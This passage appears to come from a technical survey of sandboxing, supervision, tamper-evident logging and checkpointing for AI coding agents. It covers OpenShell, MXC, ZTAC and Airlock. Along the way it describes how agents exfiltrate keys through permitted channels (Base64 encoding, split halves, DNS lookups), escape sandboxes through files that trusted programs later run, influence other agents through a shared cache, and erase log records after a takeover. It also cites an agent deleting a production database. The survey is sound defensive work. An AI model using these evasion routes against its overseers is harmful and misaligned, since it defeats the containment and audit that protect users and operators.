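ZTAC's result depends heavily on the reviewer. If the reviewer approved all 14 held requests, as many as 16 attacks could succeed. Commey did not study how well reviewers judge these requests or how quickly they tire of them, though the 46 ordinary operations produced only 8 prompts.

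Commey also designed the defence and the attacks, and tested them on a single small Python project without a real agent. While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC itself, seven of them further cases of the same gap. In one, a reviewer approved reading a harmless certificate through a link, and a script then pointed the link at `.env` before the agent used the approval. Commey fixed all eight but reports still finding new cases while extending the tests. The count of two is therefore probably too optimistic for attacks in general, but the large difference between ZTAC and the simpler set-ups is more convincing.

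The lost functions matter more than the delay, which is about 4 milliseconds per request and 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds for each program the broker starts. The three failed workflows needed a child process, a Python virtual environment (a private folder of packages), or the shortcut `git commit -a`. Building software usually involves child processes, so many developers would find this profile too strict. Moving ZTAC to Linux would also take more than translation, because Landlock can't exclude one file from a folder it otherwise allows.

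The sales program avoids most of these problems because the controller creates `/work/in` and nobody else can put a link there. But the program controls `/work/out` and could make `summary.json` a link to something else, so the controller checks that it is an ordinary file before copying it out.

### How current tools write profiles

The four tools below differ in what their profiles can express and in where people write them.

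| Tool | Form of the profile | What it can limit | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA OpenShell | YAML file (another text format for settings) | folders, user identity, destinations for each program, web requests, where credentials may go | no fields for processor, memory or time |
| Microsoft MXC | JSON settings | file paths, network, clipboard and display, time | which limits work on the chosen system |
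| Docker Sandboxes | settings for each sandbox, with organisation-wide policies in a separate product | which tool servers each sandbox can use; files and network through the separate product | whether the organisation has the separate product |
| nono | profiles for a local sandbox | commands, system calls, files (including cutting them short), network | Pillar Security considers this approach unsuitable for platforms with many customers |

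OpenShell has the most detailed policy language for network access. A policy can let one program read from GitHub's interface while refusing it to every other program in the sandbox. Processor, memory and time limits must be set outside the policy, so a hash of the policy does not cover them. Docker keeps the credentials for its tool servers in a separate store and lets a user give one project access to GitHub but not others. Pillar Security's *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code* is the source for the description of nono's limits.

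Microsoft's MXC (Microsoft Execution Containers) is the most ambitious of the four because it tries to use one profile format on Windows, macOS and Linux. A program reads the profile, picks an isolation method and translates the profile into that method's rules, as Origin explains. Any limit that the translation drops is not enforced. In the June 2026 preview, some policies that users could write had no effect and produced no warning, according to a developer's post, *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* (2026). According to the preview's own notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, nobody should treat its profiles as security boundaries yet.

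Microsoft released MXC 1.0 on 7 October 2026. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) gives an example that makes the current folder read-only, denies all outgoing connections and stops the program after 30 seconds. It still advises developers to confirm that these rules work on their chosen system. Tests like those in *SandboxEval* can help.

Good profiles also have gaps. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono, and two of TNG's own sandboxes against six attack methods. None of the four blocked everything, but TNG found all of them better than no sandbox.

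### Profiles from a trial run

Strict profiles often break ordinary work. *Custom coding agent sandboxing with nono* is a developer's account of this problem. Keeping the build files for the Go programming language in unusual folders caused trouble with the sandboxes built into coding agents, and the developer eventually switched to nono with a custom set-up.

Some tools reduce this work by watching a program run and writing a profile from what it did. Assay's *Coding-Agent Governance* describes one that records the files an agent uses and the programs it starts, then produces a suggested policy. Assay recommends a first run in a mode that logs violations without blocking them.

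The suggested profile permits whatever the program did during the trial, including anything it should not have done. If the sales program followed an instruction hidden in `sales.csv` and read a private key during the trial, the new profile would let it read the key every time. The trial can also miss something the program needs only at the end of the month. A model may write a different program for each request, so a profile learned from one may not suit the next. A person should treat the suggested profile as a draft, and the trial should use made-up data and no real credentials.

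For network destinations, NVIDIA recommends starting with a minimal policy and using the log of refused connections to find what is missing. This seems safer than logging without blocking, because an unexpected connection fails until someone allows it. In MXC, for example, CodeReport Global notes that audit mode turns off the sandbox's security, so it is suitable only for code that the developer already trusts.

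### Harm through permitted actions

The two attacks that succeeded against ZTAC broke none of its rules. The agent could read an access key and could send data to a listed server, so it sent the key there. In one attack it first rewrote the key in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text, and in the other it sent the key in two halves. ZTAC scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, but neither the encoded key nor the halves looked like one. *Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) also reports getting data out of an agent running in NVIDIA's sandbox.

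Commey suggests either tracking sensitive data as it moves through the system or making sure that no cell has both sensitive data and a way to send it out. The second is simpler, and the sales profile mostly achieves it, since the program can read private figures but has no network access. The program can still hide customers' names in `summary.json`, where a limit on the file's name and size won't detect them. That matters if the summary goes to someone who isn't allowed to see the original data.

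Permitted writes can cause harm after the cell is destroyed. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Pillar Security found ways for the agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity to get past their sandboxes. The agent wrote a file in the project folder, as it was allowed to do, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it. ZTAC holds such writes for review if it recognises the file type, but someone has to keep the list of types up to date. A list is not enough for a Makefile, which contains a project's build instructions. An agent may have good reason to edit one, and the developer will run it at the next build, so somebody has to read the change.

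Separate cells can also affect one another through a resource they are all allowed to use. Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green, a cryptographer, on agents in separate sandboxes that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. Giving each cell its own cache, or a read-only copy, would close this route, though downloads would take longer.

Finally, a sandbox profile can't set an account's permissions on an outside service. If generated code has a GitHub credential that can delete repositories, a proxy can refuse the delete requests it recognises, but it is safer to issue a credential that can't delete anything.

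## The controller that starts, supervises and logs the cell

Besides enforcing the profile, the controller has to stop the run when its time is up or someone orders a halt, and clean up when a step fails halfway. This work can be described as a state machine, in which a run is always in one of a few named states and only certain events move it to the next.

### The states of a run

| State | What the controller has done | What moves the run on | If the next step fails |
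|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | received the program, its input and the profile | the request is valid and there is room for a cell | refuse the request; if a cell is half-built, remove it |
| Prepared | created the cell and applied every limit | the kernel or virtual machine monitor confirms the limits | remove the cell without starting the program |
| Running | started the program | the program ends, time runs out, or a halt order arrives | if the cell will not freeze, cut off its network and kill it |
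| Frozen | paused every process in the cell | nothing in the cell is still changing | retry the copy, then follow a standing rule on whether to keep the cell |
| Captured | copied out the files and logs | the copies match their hashes | retry the removal and mark the cell as not fully destroyed |
| Destroyed | ended the processes, revoked access and removed storage | a check finds nothing left | keep the unsigned details and retry the signature |
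| Recorded | signed and stored the record | nothing; the run is over | |

Existing controllers use other names for these states, and some go straight from running to destroyed.

If something fails before the program starts, no untrusted code has run, so the controller can discard the half-built cell and try again. Retrying is riskier once the program has started, because it may already have sent an email or changed a remote file, and a second attempt would repeat that action. A second attempt should therefore have its own cell and its own record.

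Refusals and crashes need records too. Otherwise hostile code could keep a run out of the records by making it fail.

The controller's job is harder when it can't determine whether a step succeeded. Mainbrella's *When the machine boots but the reply disappears* (2026), an engineering post from a company that hosts Linux machines, starts with a controller that requests a new machine. The machine boots, but the reply gets lost. The controller can't easily distinguish this from a request that never arrived. If it sends the request again, it may end up with two machines and a record of only one.

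In Mainbrella, each customer account has one coordinator, which handles requests one at a time. Before a machine boots, the coordinator records a reservation for its slot and computing allowance, so two requests can't both take the last slot. It then releases its lock so that several machines can boot at once. If a delayed boot request arrives after its slot has gone to another machine, the runtime rejects the request because its reservation is out of date.

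If the controller crashes, it can find and freeze the cell after restarting, as long as it wrote the cell's identifier and the state "running" to disk before it started the program. If it kept that information only in memory, the cell may carry on with no timer. Repeating an order to destroy a cell is safer than repeating an order to start one, provided the destroy order names the particular cell and not just the slot it occupied.

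### Time limits and halt orders

The timer has to be outside the cell because code that takes over a guest kernel can change the guest's clock. It should also count elapsed time, not only processor time, because a program can wait a long time for an attacker's instructions while using almost no processor time.

A time limit doesn't cap the amount of harm. Red Hat, which sells Linux and AI software to businesses, mentions an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds, with no way to recover it. A 60-second limit would not have prevented the deletion.

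When time runs out, the controller can kill the processes immediately or freeze them first. Linux can pause every process in a control group, and a virtual machine monitor can pause a whole microVM. Freezing preserves the contents of memory for later examination. For the sales program, killing the processes immediately is probably good enough.

A halt order stops a run that is still within its limits, usually because a person or a monitoring system has detected something suspicious. Freezing the cell doesn't recall requests that have already left it, so a job the code has started on another company's server will continue. A halt should therefore also close the cell's connections and revoke its credentials. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell can revoke credentials while a sandbox is running.

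The order also has to reach the software that enforces it. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described a design in May 2026 in which the supervisor fetched its settings from the gateway and kept the last good ones if a refresh failed. This lets ordinary work continue when the connection drops, but a supervisor that is cut off would presumably also continue to apply a permission that someone had just withdrawn. A stricter controller could grant permission to run for, say, 30 seconds at a time and freeze the cell if nobody renews it.

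NVIDIA also sells hardware for this. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, which monitors agents from BlueField-4, a networking device with its own processors. Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a policy violation. Detection may take much longer, especially if the agent does harm through actions that the policy permits.

### OpenShell's four parts

OpenShell's controller consists of several programs, which makes it easier to see what each part has to be trusted with. OpenShell is also changing quickly. NVIDIA announced version 0.1.0 on 28 September 2026 (Blanco, 2026, *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA*). In November, NVIDIA contributed it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The organisations that build OpenShell into their products will now govern it (Barkley, 2026, *NVIDIA Expands Open Source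 Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*).

In the design Abdollahi and colleagues describe, users create agents through the gateway and give it the policies and credentials. The compute driver puts the sandbox and its supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor. The supervisor makes the approved connections on the agent's behalf. Inside the sandbox, the unprivileged broker starts the agent, intercepts its network calls and applies the Landlock rules to its files.

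The supervisor used to be inside the sandbox as well, and in May NVIDIA called it the "local security boundary". In that design, code that broke out of its restrictions would have been next to the software that checked its requests and handled its credentials. By October, NVIDIA described a supervisor that runs completely separately from the sandbox.

NVIDIA also lists a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check a policy against a ceiling set by the organisation. It either proves that the policy's permissions stay below the ceiling or finds a specific action that exceeds it. This is useful when an agent's owner proposes a change that a reviewer might misread. But the prover checks a model of the permissions, so it can't find bugs in the software that enforces them.

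The gateway is an attractive target because it can change policies. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, OpenShell 0.1.6, released on 27 October, was the first version whose gateway would not start unless authentication was configured. The same release added suspend and resume, OpenShell's closest equivalent to the frozen state. Version 0.1.7, released a week later, changed the audit log format, so software that reads the old format may need updating.

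The cost and management effort of running all this look considerable, according to LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026).

### One network request through OpenShell

Suppose a later version of the sales program converts its totals into euros, using an exchange rate from a currency service that requires a key. The steps below combine the current architecture with the checks in NVIDIA's guide to OpenShell's controls. The guide predates version 0.1, so some details may have changed.

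1. The program asks the kernel to open a connection. The broker intercepts the call and forwards it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor looks for a rule that matches the destination and the calling program. If it finds none, it refuses the connection and logs the refusal.
3. The supervisor looks up the service's network address. It refuses most internal addresses unless the policy declares them. Some it always refuses, including the one where a cloud machine can ask for information about itself, which often includes credentials.
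4. The supervisor decrypts the request. It can do this because OpenShell creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and sets the sandbox's programs to trust it. If the rule calls for inspection, the supervisor checks that the program is fetching a rate and not, for example, changing the account's settings.
5. The supervisor replaces the placeholder in the request with the real key.
6. The supervisor opens its own connection to the currency service, sends the request and passes the answer back.

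Inspection in step 4 is optional. If a rule lists only a destination and a program, the program can send anything to that destination once connected. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described a separate route for requests to the AI model in the April 2026 design. OpenShell removed any credentials supplied by the sandbox, added the real ones and forwarded the request to the configured model without checking the ordinary network rules.

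The check on the calling program in step 2 is weaker than the check on the destination. OpenShell hashes a program's file the first time the program connects, and refuses later connections if the file has changed. This catches a program replaced after its first connection, but not one replaced before it. Now that the supervisor is outside the sandbox, it presumably depends on the broker to identify the calling program. Hostile code that controlled the broker could then impersonate any program, but it still couldn't reach an unlisted destination, because the supervisor makes the real connection.

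Code in the sandbox is not given the key, but it can still have the supervisor use the key for anything the policy allows. Abdollahi and colleagues also point out that a service might leak a credential in its response, for instance by repeating the request's headers. The supervisor would then pass the key into the sandbox.

### Where the agent sits

So far the program and the agent that wrote it have shared a sandbox, but they don't have to. Red Hat studied more than 20 sandboxing products and sorted them into three arrangements.

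| What is in the cell | Where the credentials are | Who ends the cell | Where Red Hat suggests using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole agent, with its tools and code | outside; a proxy controls access to services | the sandbox runtime (in OpenShell, the gateway) | developers' laptops and automated build systems |
| The agent's tools and code, while a platform runs its reasoning elsewhere | outside; the platform adds them at the network boundary | the platform | services with many customers, and production work |
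| Only the code that the agent generates | with the agent, which has full access to them | the developer's own program | a first step for agents already in use |

Putting the whole agent in the cell protects the surrounding machine, which may hold real credentials, but state from a long session then accumulates in one place. Separating the reasoning from the tools lets the platform use a new cell for each job. In one of Red Hat's demonstrations, Anthropic hosts an agent's reasoning while a worker program on the customer's machines collects the agent's tasks. The worker creates an OpenShell sandbox for each session, passes in a key for that environment but not the customer's main key, and removes the sandbox at the end.

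Sandboxing only the generated code is the easiest arrangement to add to an existing agent, but also the weakest. The agent reads whatever comes out of the cell, so hostile text in a program's output could lead it to misuse its credentials. The developer's program must also end the cell, which may keep running if that program crashes first. Red Hat recommends a stronger arrangement for any agent with access to production systems. Its implementations were early demonstrations, not finished products.

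### Outside the cell's compromise domain

In any of these arrangements, if hostile code that compromises the cell also compromises the controller, it can control the log, raise its own limits and use every credential the controller holds. It can also sign a false record with the controller's real key, and the signature will pass every check.

Running the controller in a separate container from the agent protects it only partly, because one flaw in the host's kernel could expose both containers. Running both in one confidential virtual machine protects them from the host but leaves the controller exposed to the agent. *Airlock* (Abdollahi et al., November 2026) therefore runs each in its own confidential virtual machine.

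The agent runs in the workload VM, inside an OpenShell sandbox with its tools and the broker. The gateway, compute driver and supervisor run in the Airlock VM. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a set of processor features for confidential virtual machines, isolates the two VMs from each other and from the host. The design assumes that an attacker has already escaped the sandbox and controls the workload VM's kernel, and that the host may be malicious and working with the attacker.

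The workload VM has no network card or disk of its own. It has two virtual devices, one for network connections and one for files, and the Airlock VM answers every request made through them. The two machines exchange data in a region of memory that nothing else can use. Before they do, trusted firmware checks that each machine's policy names the other by its measurement, and it removes any memory that the workload VM shares with the host. Neither machine can change its policy afterward.

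When one virtual machine has data waiting for another, the host normally relays the signal. Abdollahi and colleagues modified the firmware to deliver these signals without going through the host, which cut the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds.

The Airlock VM applies the user's policy to file access a second time. This check covers everything in the workload VM, including the broker, and an attacker who controls the workload's kernel can bypass Landlock but not this check. The Airlock VM also refuses to follow symbolic links out of the shared folder. The supervisor opens the channel that carries network requests from the broker and accepts no connections from the broker's side, which reduces the attack surface.

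This protection depends on the processor and firmware working as Arm describes, the user choosing a sensible policy, and everything in the Airlock VM handling hostile requests correctly. That includes its Linux kernel, the supervisor and the software behind the two devices. Abdollahi and colleagues aim to keep the trusted code small. The interface the agent can reach is narrow, but a whole Linux kernel is a lot of code to trust.

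The guarantees do not cover physical attacks, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent or misuse of services that the policy allows. Hidden channels also remain possible, because the host has to handle some requests from the workload VM, and an agent colluding with the host could encode data in their contents or timing. The host also decides when each machine gets processor time, which lets an honest operator halt an agent but also lets a dishonest one stop any run.

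Stored data needs a further layer of protection, because a malicious host could otherwise replace the disk with an older copy. Abdollahi and colleagues tried one such layer. Even without Airlock, it cut the speed of large reads from 112 to 14 megabytes per second. They attribute the slowdown to the test board's lack of hardware support for encryption.

### What Airlock costs

No processor with Arm CCA was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues built their prototype. They measured its speed on a Radxa development board that emulates the missing features in software, so the figures are approximate. They compared the prototype with ordinary OpenShell, with all its parts in one confidential virtual machine. They gave an agent 12 tasks and ran each task six times on each system.

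| Average per task | OpenShell in one machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end time | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Waiting for the AI model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | -1% |
| Local system time | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |

Local work was a third slower with Airlock, but a user would notice a much smaller slowdown because tasks spent most of their time waiting for the model. The measurements are noisy because the agent didn't take the same steps each time. For example, disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock, but the agent happened to need fewer steps for them. Local system time per step rose by 28%.

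Throughput between the agent and its supervisor fell by 51 to 70%, but the slowest result was 4.1 gigabits per second, above the 2.5 that the board's network card can manage. Local tool calls in the network-heavy tasks still took 39% longer, and Abdollahi and colleagues think the lower throughput may be part of the reason. File operations slowed by at most 14% in most tests, but when a program waited for every small write to reach the disk, throughput fell by 35% and each write took 2.5 times as long.

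The 7% slowdown excludes any overhead from moving an ordinary sandbox into a confidential virtual machine, because the comparison system already ran in one. However, some of the slowdown may come from Airlock splitting three virtual processors between two machines, while the comparison system had all three to itself. The experiments tested function and speed, but the case for Airlock's security is based on an analysis of the design. It would be more convincing if skilled attackers had tried to break the prototype.

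### A log that shows tampering

Even when the log is outside the cell, someone may take over the controller later and rewrite the history. A hash chain makes this detectable. Each new hash covers the latest record and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)
```

`H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, `record_i` is the log's i-th record, and `h_0` is a fixed starting value. For the sales program, the first three records might be:

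```
record_1: loaded profile, hash 7c1e...
record_2: program opened sales.csv
record_3: program created summary.json
```

The hash `h_3` depends on all three. If someone changes `record_2` to name a different file, `h_2` changes, and so does every hash after it. Deleting a record from the middle or reordering the records has the same effect.

The chain alone won't stop an attacker who can rewrite the whole log, because the attacker can also recalculate every hash and make the forged chain consistent. Someone else therefore has to hold a copy of a later hash, which is called anchoring. Suppose the controller sends `h_100` to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An attacker who takes over the controller at record 120 can't alter the first 100 records without producing an `h_100` that differs from the ledger's copy. Records 101 to 120 have no such protection,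 so anchoring more often leaves fewer records exposed.

An anchored hash reveals that a record has changed or gone missing, but nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. The record can survive deletion only if a copy is also stored externally.

### Airlock's ledger

Airlock anchors its log in Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service run by Microsoft. The log starts with a token signed by the hardware, which links it to the software that wrote it. It then holds four kinds of record:

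- each network or file policy that Airlock loads, with its hash
- each decision to allow or refuse a file request
- each new connection that the sandbox opens, with its destination
- each connection or domain name lookup that leaves the Airlock VM

The two kinds of connection record overlap on purpose. An auditor can compare what the sandbox asked for with what actually left the device.

Airlock records every file creation, renaming and deletion, but summarises reads and writes in one record per open file because agents make far too many file requests to log each one. It also records that a network connection opened or closed and its destination, but not what the agent sent. It records nothing about incoming traffic. The two attacks that got past ZTAC, in which an agent sent a secret key to a permitted server, would look like ordinary connections in this log.

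Every two seconds by default, Airlock gathers the new records into a batch and calculates its Merkle root, a single hash made by hashing each record, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one is left. Airlock sends the outside ledger this root, the latest hash in the chain, and as many full records as fit in 8 kilobytes. The ledger returns a signed receipt. If nothing has happened for ten seconds, Airlock logs a heartbeat record so a verifier can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

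Airlock holds each new encrypted web connection (HTTPS) until the outside ledger has accepted its record, because nobody can undo a connection after the data has gone. The wait averages 259 milliseconds. Tasks in the experiments opened an average of 14.6 such connections, mostly to the AI model, so the wait added 3.8 seconds per task. File requests don't wait, and logging them added only 0.07 seconds. The average task took 95.0 seconds with the ledger on, 4% longer than the 91.4 seconds Airlock took without it and about 11% longer than the comparison system.

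If an attacker takes over the Airlock VM, the records already anchored are safe as long as the outside ledger is trustworthy. Microsoft researchers helped design Airlock, and a customer who doesn't want to rely on Microsoft would need a different ledger. Anything logged after the takeover can't be trusted, because the attacker controls the software that writes it. The attacker can also erase records of the last few seconds of file requests, unencrypted web requests and domain name lookups, because Airlock lets these through before anchoring their records. Losing the lookup records may matter more than it seems, since code can smuggle out small amounts of data in the names it looks up.

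Another gap is that when a batch exceeds the 8-kilobyte limit, the outside ledger gets only the first records in full, plus a count of the rest. An attacker could create thousands of files just before doing something worse, then take over the Airlock VM and delete its copy of the log. Investigators would know how many records were missing but not what was in them.

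## Capturing the state of a running cell

A log can show that the sales program created `summary.json`, but not what the file contained or what the program had in memory at the time. The controller has to capture those separately. How much it should keep depends on what someone may want to find out later.

| What the controller keeps | What it can show later | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declared outputs | the result the user received | anything else the program wrote |
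| All changed files | what the program added, altered or deleted in the cell | files it only read, and temporary files it deleted before the capture |
| Process memory | data, commands and keys the program held at that moment | anything it had already overwritten |
| Process list and open connections | which programs were running, what started them and which addresses they were connected to | programs and connections that had already ended |
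| Whole-machine image | all of the above, plus the state of the guest kernel | whatever happened on other machines |

The declared output is probably enough for the sales program, but the rest of the cell's state matters when something has gone wrong. Goldoni and Stoyanov, in *Investigating Security Incidents with Forensic Snapshots in Kubernetes*, captured a web application during an attack. One checkpoint showed only a program waiting for connections. Another, four seconds later, showed an open connection and, in memory, part of a database query for the administrator's password. In a second attack, three checkpoints two seconds apart showed an ordinary address lookup, then a command shell, then a command listing every file on the disk. The changed files alone would probably not have revealed either attack, and a single checkpoint would have missed most of the second.

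### Saving files

Before exporting a declared output such as `summary.json`, the controller should wait for the program to end or freeze it. Otherwise the copy could contain part of an old version and part of a new one.

Saving every changed file is also fairly simple, because most containers use a layered filesystem. The lower layers are read-only and hold the operating system, Python and so on. The top layer is writable and starts out empty. When a program edits a file from a lower layer, the filesystem copies the file into the top layer and changes the copy. When a program deletes such a file, the filesystem puts a marker in the top layer that hides it. The controller can therefore save only the top layer and record the hash of the lower ones.

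The captured state of a running cell usually takes up little space. In a small example from *Forensic container analysis* (2023), published by the Kubernetes container-management project, the changed files took up 3 kilobytes and the saved memory 8.6 megabytes.

### Saving processes with CRIU

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is a Linux tool that saves running processes to files. It works in four steps:

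1. It freezes all the processes it is going to save.
2. It asks the kernel about each one: its parent, its open files and connections, and which parts of memory it uses.
3. It inserts a small piece of code into each process to help copy out the contents of its memory.
4. It writes everything to a set of image files, removes the inserted code, and lets the processes continue or ends them.

The kernel can also mark each page of memory (usually 4 kilobytes) that changes after a checkpoint, so the next checkpoint needs to save only those pages.

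In the Kubernetes example, CRIU took 101 milliseconds to freeze the container's three processes and then held them frozen for another 120. It examined 7,800 memory pages and saved 2,198. The saved files listed the three programs by name, and an ordinary text search of the memory image found a secret that the developer had planted.

Kubernetes' *KEP-2008* proposed this feature as a way to copy a suspicious container without stopping it or alerting an attacker inside. Analysts can then restore the copy in a separate sandbox. Checkpointing takes longer when the container is using more memory, and it can fail if the container uses a graphics processor or other special hardware that CRIU doesn't support. According to CRIU, the feature has been on by default since Kubernetes 1.30.

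### Saving a whole microVM

To capture a running microVM, the controller first pauses it through the virtual machine monitor. Firecracker, for example, then writes the guest's memory to one file and the state of its processors and virtual devices to another. It doesn't save the disk, so the controller has to copy the disk files before resuming the machine.

A full snapshot normally contains all the memory given to the guest, so the sales program's 512 MB machine would produce a 512 MB file even if the program used little of that memory. Later snapshots can save just the pages that have changed, but someone has to merge them into the first snapshot in the right order before restoring the machine.

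A snapshot can easily miss data on its way into or out of the machine. *Architecture*, from the documentation for crosvm, another virtual machine monitor, explains that programs on the host may still be sending data after the guest has paused. If the guest resumes, it reads the data as usual, but a machine restored from the snapshot never gets it unless the monitor also collects and saves the waiting data.

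### Files and memory from the same moment

Suppose a longer version of the sales program processes regions one at a time, adding each region's total to `summary.json` and keeping a count of finished regions in memory. The controller saves the memory after region 3, but by the time it copies the file, the program has finished region 4. If someone restores the program from the saved memory and the copied file, it will process region 4 again and the summary will include that region twice. An auditor comparing the two would find four totals in the file but a count of three in memory, and might suspect that something else had written to the file.

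The controller avoids this by freezing every process that can change the files and saving both parts before resuming them. When several containers work together, it has to freeze them all at once. Kubernetes initially supported only one container at a time and left freezing several together for a later version.

Sometimes a sandbox's memory doesn't need to be saved. *TenonAgent* (2026), a system that removes idle agent sandboxes and rebuilds them later, saves only certain folders between an agent's actions. This works if each action runs as a new process, all its processes have ended, everything needed later is in those folders, and the controller keeps the agent's progress and conversation elsewhere. If the agent has left a server running that it still needs, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox in memory. Under these conditions, the saved folders are enough to restart work but not to investigate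 a hostile program, because its memory disappears when it ends.

### DeltaBox

Much of the recent work on faster checkpoints is for agents that search. An agent fixing a bug, for example, may try one change, return to a checkpoint, and try another. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files changed between steps of such a search, so saving everything each time is mostly wasted work.

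DeltaBox stores files in a layered filesystem. At a checkpoint, it makes the top layer read-only and adds a new writable layer above it. If the agent then edits `report.py`, the edited copy goes into the new layer and the old version stays in the layer below. To go back, DeltaBox switches to the older set of layers and adds an empty one on top. Ordinary Linux can't change the layers while programs have files open in them, so Dong and colleagues modified the filesystem module to allow it. A switch takes a fraction of a millisecond.

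DeltaBox captures memory with fork, a Linux operation that duplicates a process. The duplicate shares the original's memory, and the kernel copies a page only when either process changes it. DeltaBox keeps the duplicate frozen as a template while the agent continues. To return to the saved state, it ends the current agent, switches the file layers and forks a new agent from the template. It also saves the memory to disk with CRIU in the background, in case it later has to remove the template to free memory. Restoring from the disk copy takes 9.29 milliseconds.

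Dong and colleagues replayed recorded searches by an agent fixing bugs in real software projects. The table gives average times per event:

| System | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, self-hosted | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CRIU plus a copy of the files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Copying the files and repeating every earlier command | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

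DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds cause the agent no noticeable delay, because the work happens while the agent waits for the AI model. Checkpoints and restores took up 41.5% of total running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, but only 1 to 2% with DeltaBox.

The systems don't all save the same things, though. E2B and CubeSandbox save a whole virtual machine, and they spend more than half of their restore time waiting for the agent inside to respond. DeltaBox saves the agent's processes and the files for its current task, but not the guest kernel, files elsewhere in the machine, or the program that handles the agent's network connections. The 10.83 milliseconds also don't include copying the checkpoint to disk, which happens in the background, so the checkpoint briefly exists only in memory.

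### Planarian and TimeTravelContainer

Planarian also tries to undo changes on remote services. In an example from *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the database changed.

Planarian freezes the agent's container, saves the processes with CRIU, snapshots the files with ZFS, and notes its position in the list of remote calls. It then unfreezes the container. The checkpoint is valid only if every part succeeded.

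A proxy handles the remote calls. Before an agent changes a database row, the proxy saves the old values in the same transaction. To undo the changes, it restores the saved values in reverse order. The prototype supports this only for databases and rejects calls it can't undo. It also assumes nobody else is changing the same data.

In tests that took a checkpoint after each of the agent's actions, Planarian added 1 to 3% to task time. Full checkpoints added 20% on system administration tasks and 59% on software build tasks. Part of the saving comes from a fix to CRIU, which normally has to save all of a process's memory again after restoring it. Planarian continues to save only the changes. With 8 gigabytes of memory in use, this made the first checkpoint after a restore 11 times faster.

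*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, is for programs that take a long time to load. It builds on gVisor, whose substitute kernel already tracks every process, file and connection in the container, so it can duplicate a whole running container without administrator rights or changes to the host's kernel. The copies share memory until one changes a page.

TimeTravelContainer was tested with two chip-design programs. For one of them, saving a session and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds, while duplicating the container took 1.03 seconds. Running two to six duplicates used 24 to 72% less memory than running the copies separately, though the saving shrank as the copies did more work of their own. TimeTravelContainer can also "dehydrate" an idle copy by writing to disk the memory pages that only that copy uses, then freeing that memory.

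| | DeltaBox | Planarian | TimeTravelContainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | microVM | container | container on gVisor |
| What does the capturing | a program inside the guest | programs on the host | gVisor's substitute kernel |
| Remote changes | cannot undo them | can undo supported database changes | does not address them |
| Special requirement | a modified filesystem module | ZFS and CRIU | none |

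### Using these checkpoints as evidence

The developers built all three systems for search and recovery, and some of their design choices would hinder an investigation. DeltaBox captures state inside the guest, so code that takes over the guest kernel could change what it saves. DeltaBox can also skip the checkpoint after actions that only read files, which made up 77% of the checkpoints in one test. This option is off by default, and an investigator would want it to stay off because the skipped actions could include reading a private key. When space runs short, DeltaBox deletes checkpoints that the search can no longer return to. These may include checkpoints from an abandoned attempt in which the agent misbehaved.

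A dehydrated copy from TimeTravelContainer is incomplete by itself because the pages it shares with other copies stay in memory. If the controller destroys all the other copies, the file on disk is not enough to reconstruct the session.

Planarian seems closest to what an investigator needs. It captures state from outside the container, discards incomplete checkpoints, and keeps old database values, which would show what an agent had changed. But its container still depends on the host's kernel.

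Speed also matters less for evidence. A search may need dozens of checkpoints, but recording how a run ended takes only one, so a one-second pause for a full microVM snapshot, taken from the host, is usually acceptable. The controller should store the snapshot with details that tie it to the run. Goldoni and Stoyanov list the hash of the container's image, the container's identifier and the time of the checkpoint, which analysts can then match against the logs.

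### What capture adds to the risk

A memory image may contain passwords, keys and customers' data that the program never wrote to a file. As the search for the planted secret showed, anyone who gets the image can read them with basic tools. Firecracker treats snapshot files as trusted, and its only built-in check is a simple checksum that detects accidental damage to one of the files, so users have to add their own encryption and protection against tampering. Old images can also pile up. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reports that, by default, E2B keeps snapshots until someone deletes them.

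The best protection is to keep secrets out of the cell. If a proxy outside the cell adds the real key to each request, as in OpenShell, the cell's memory should contain only the placeholder. This doesn't protect `sales.csv`, because the program has to read it.

Checkpoints can also fill a disk, and Kubernetes warns that too many can make a machine unusable for other work. Hostile code might trigger captures on purpose, so a controller that automatically captures suspicious cells needs a storage limit.

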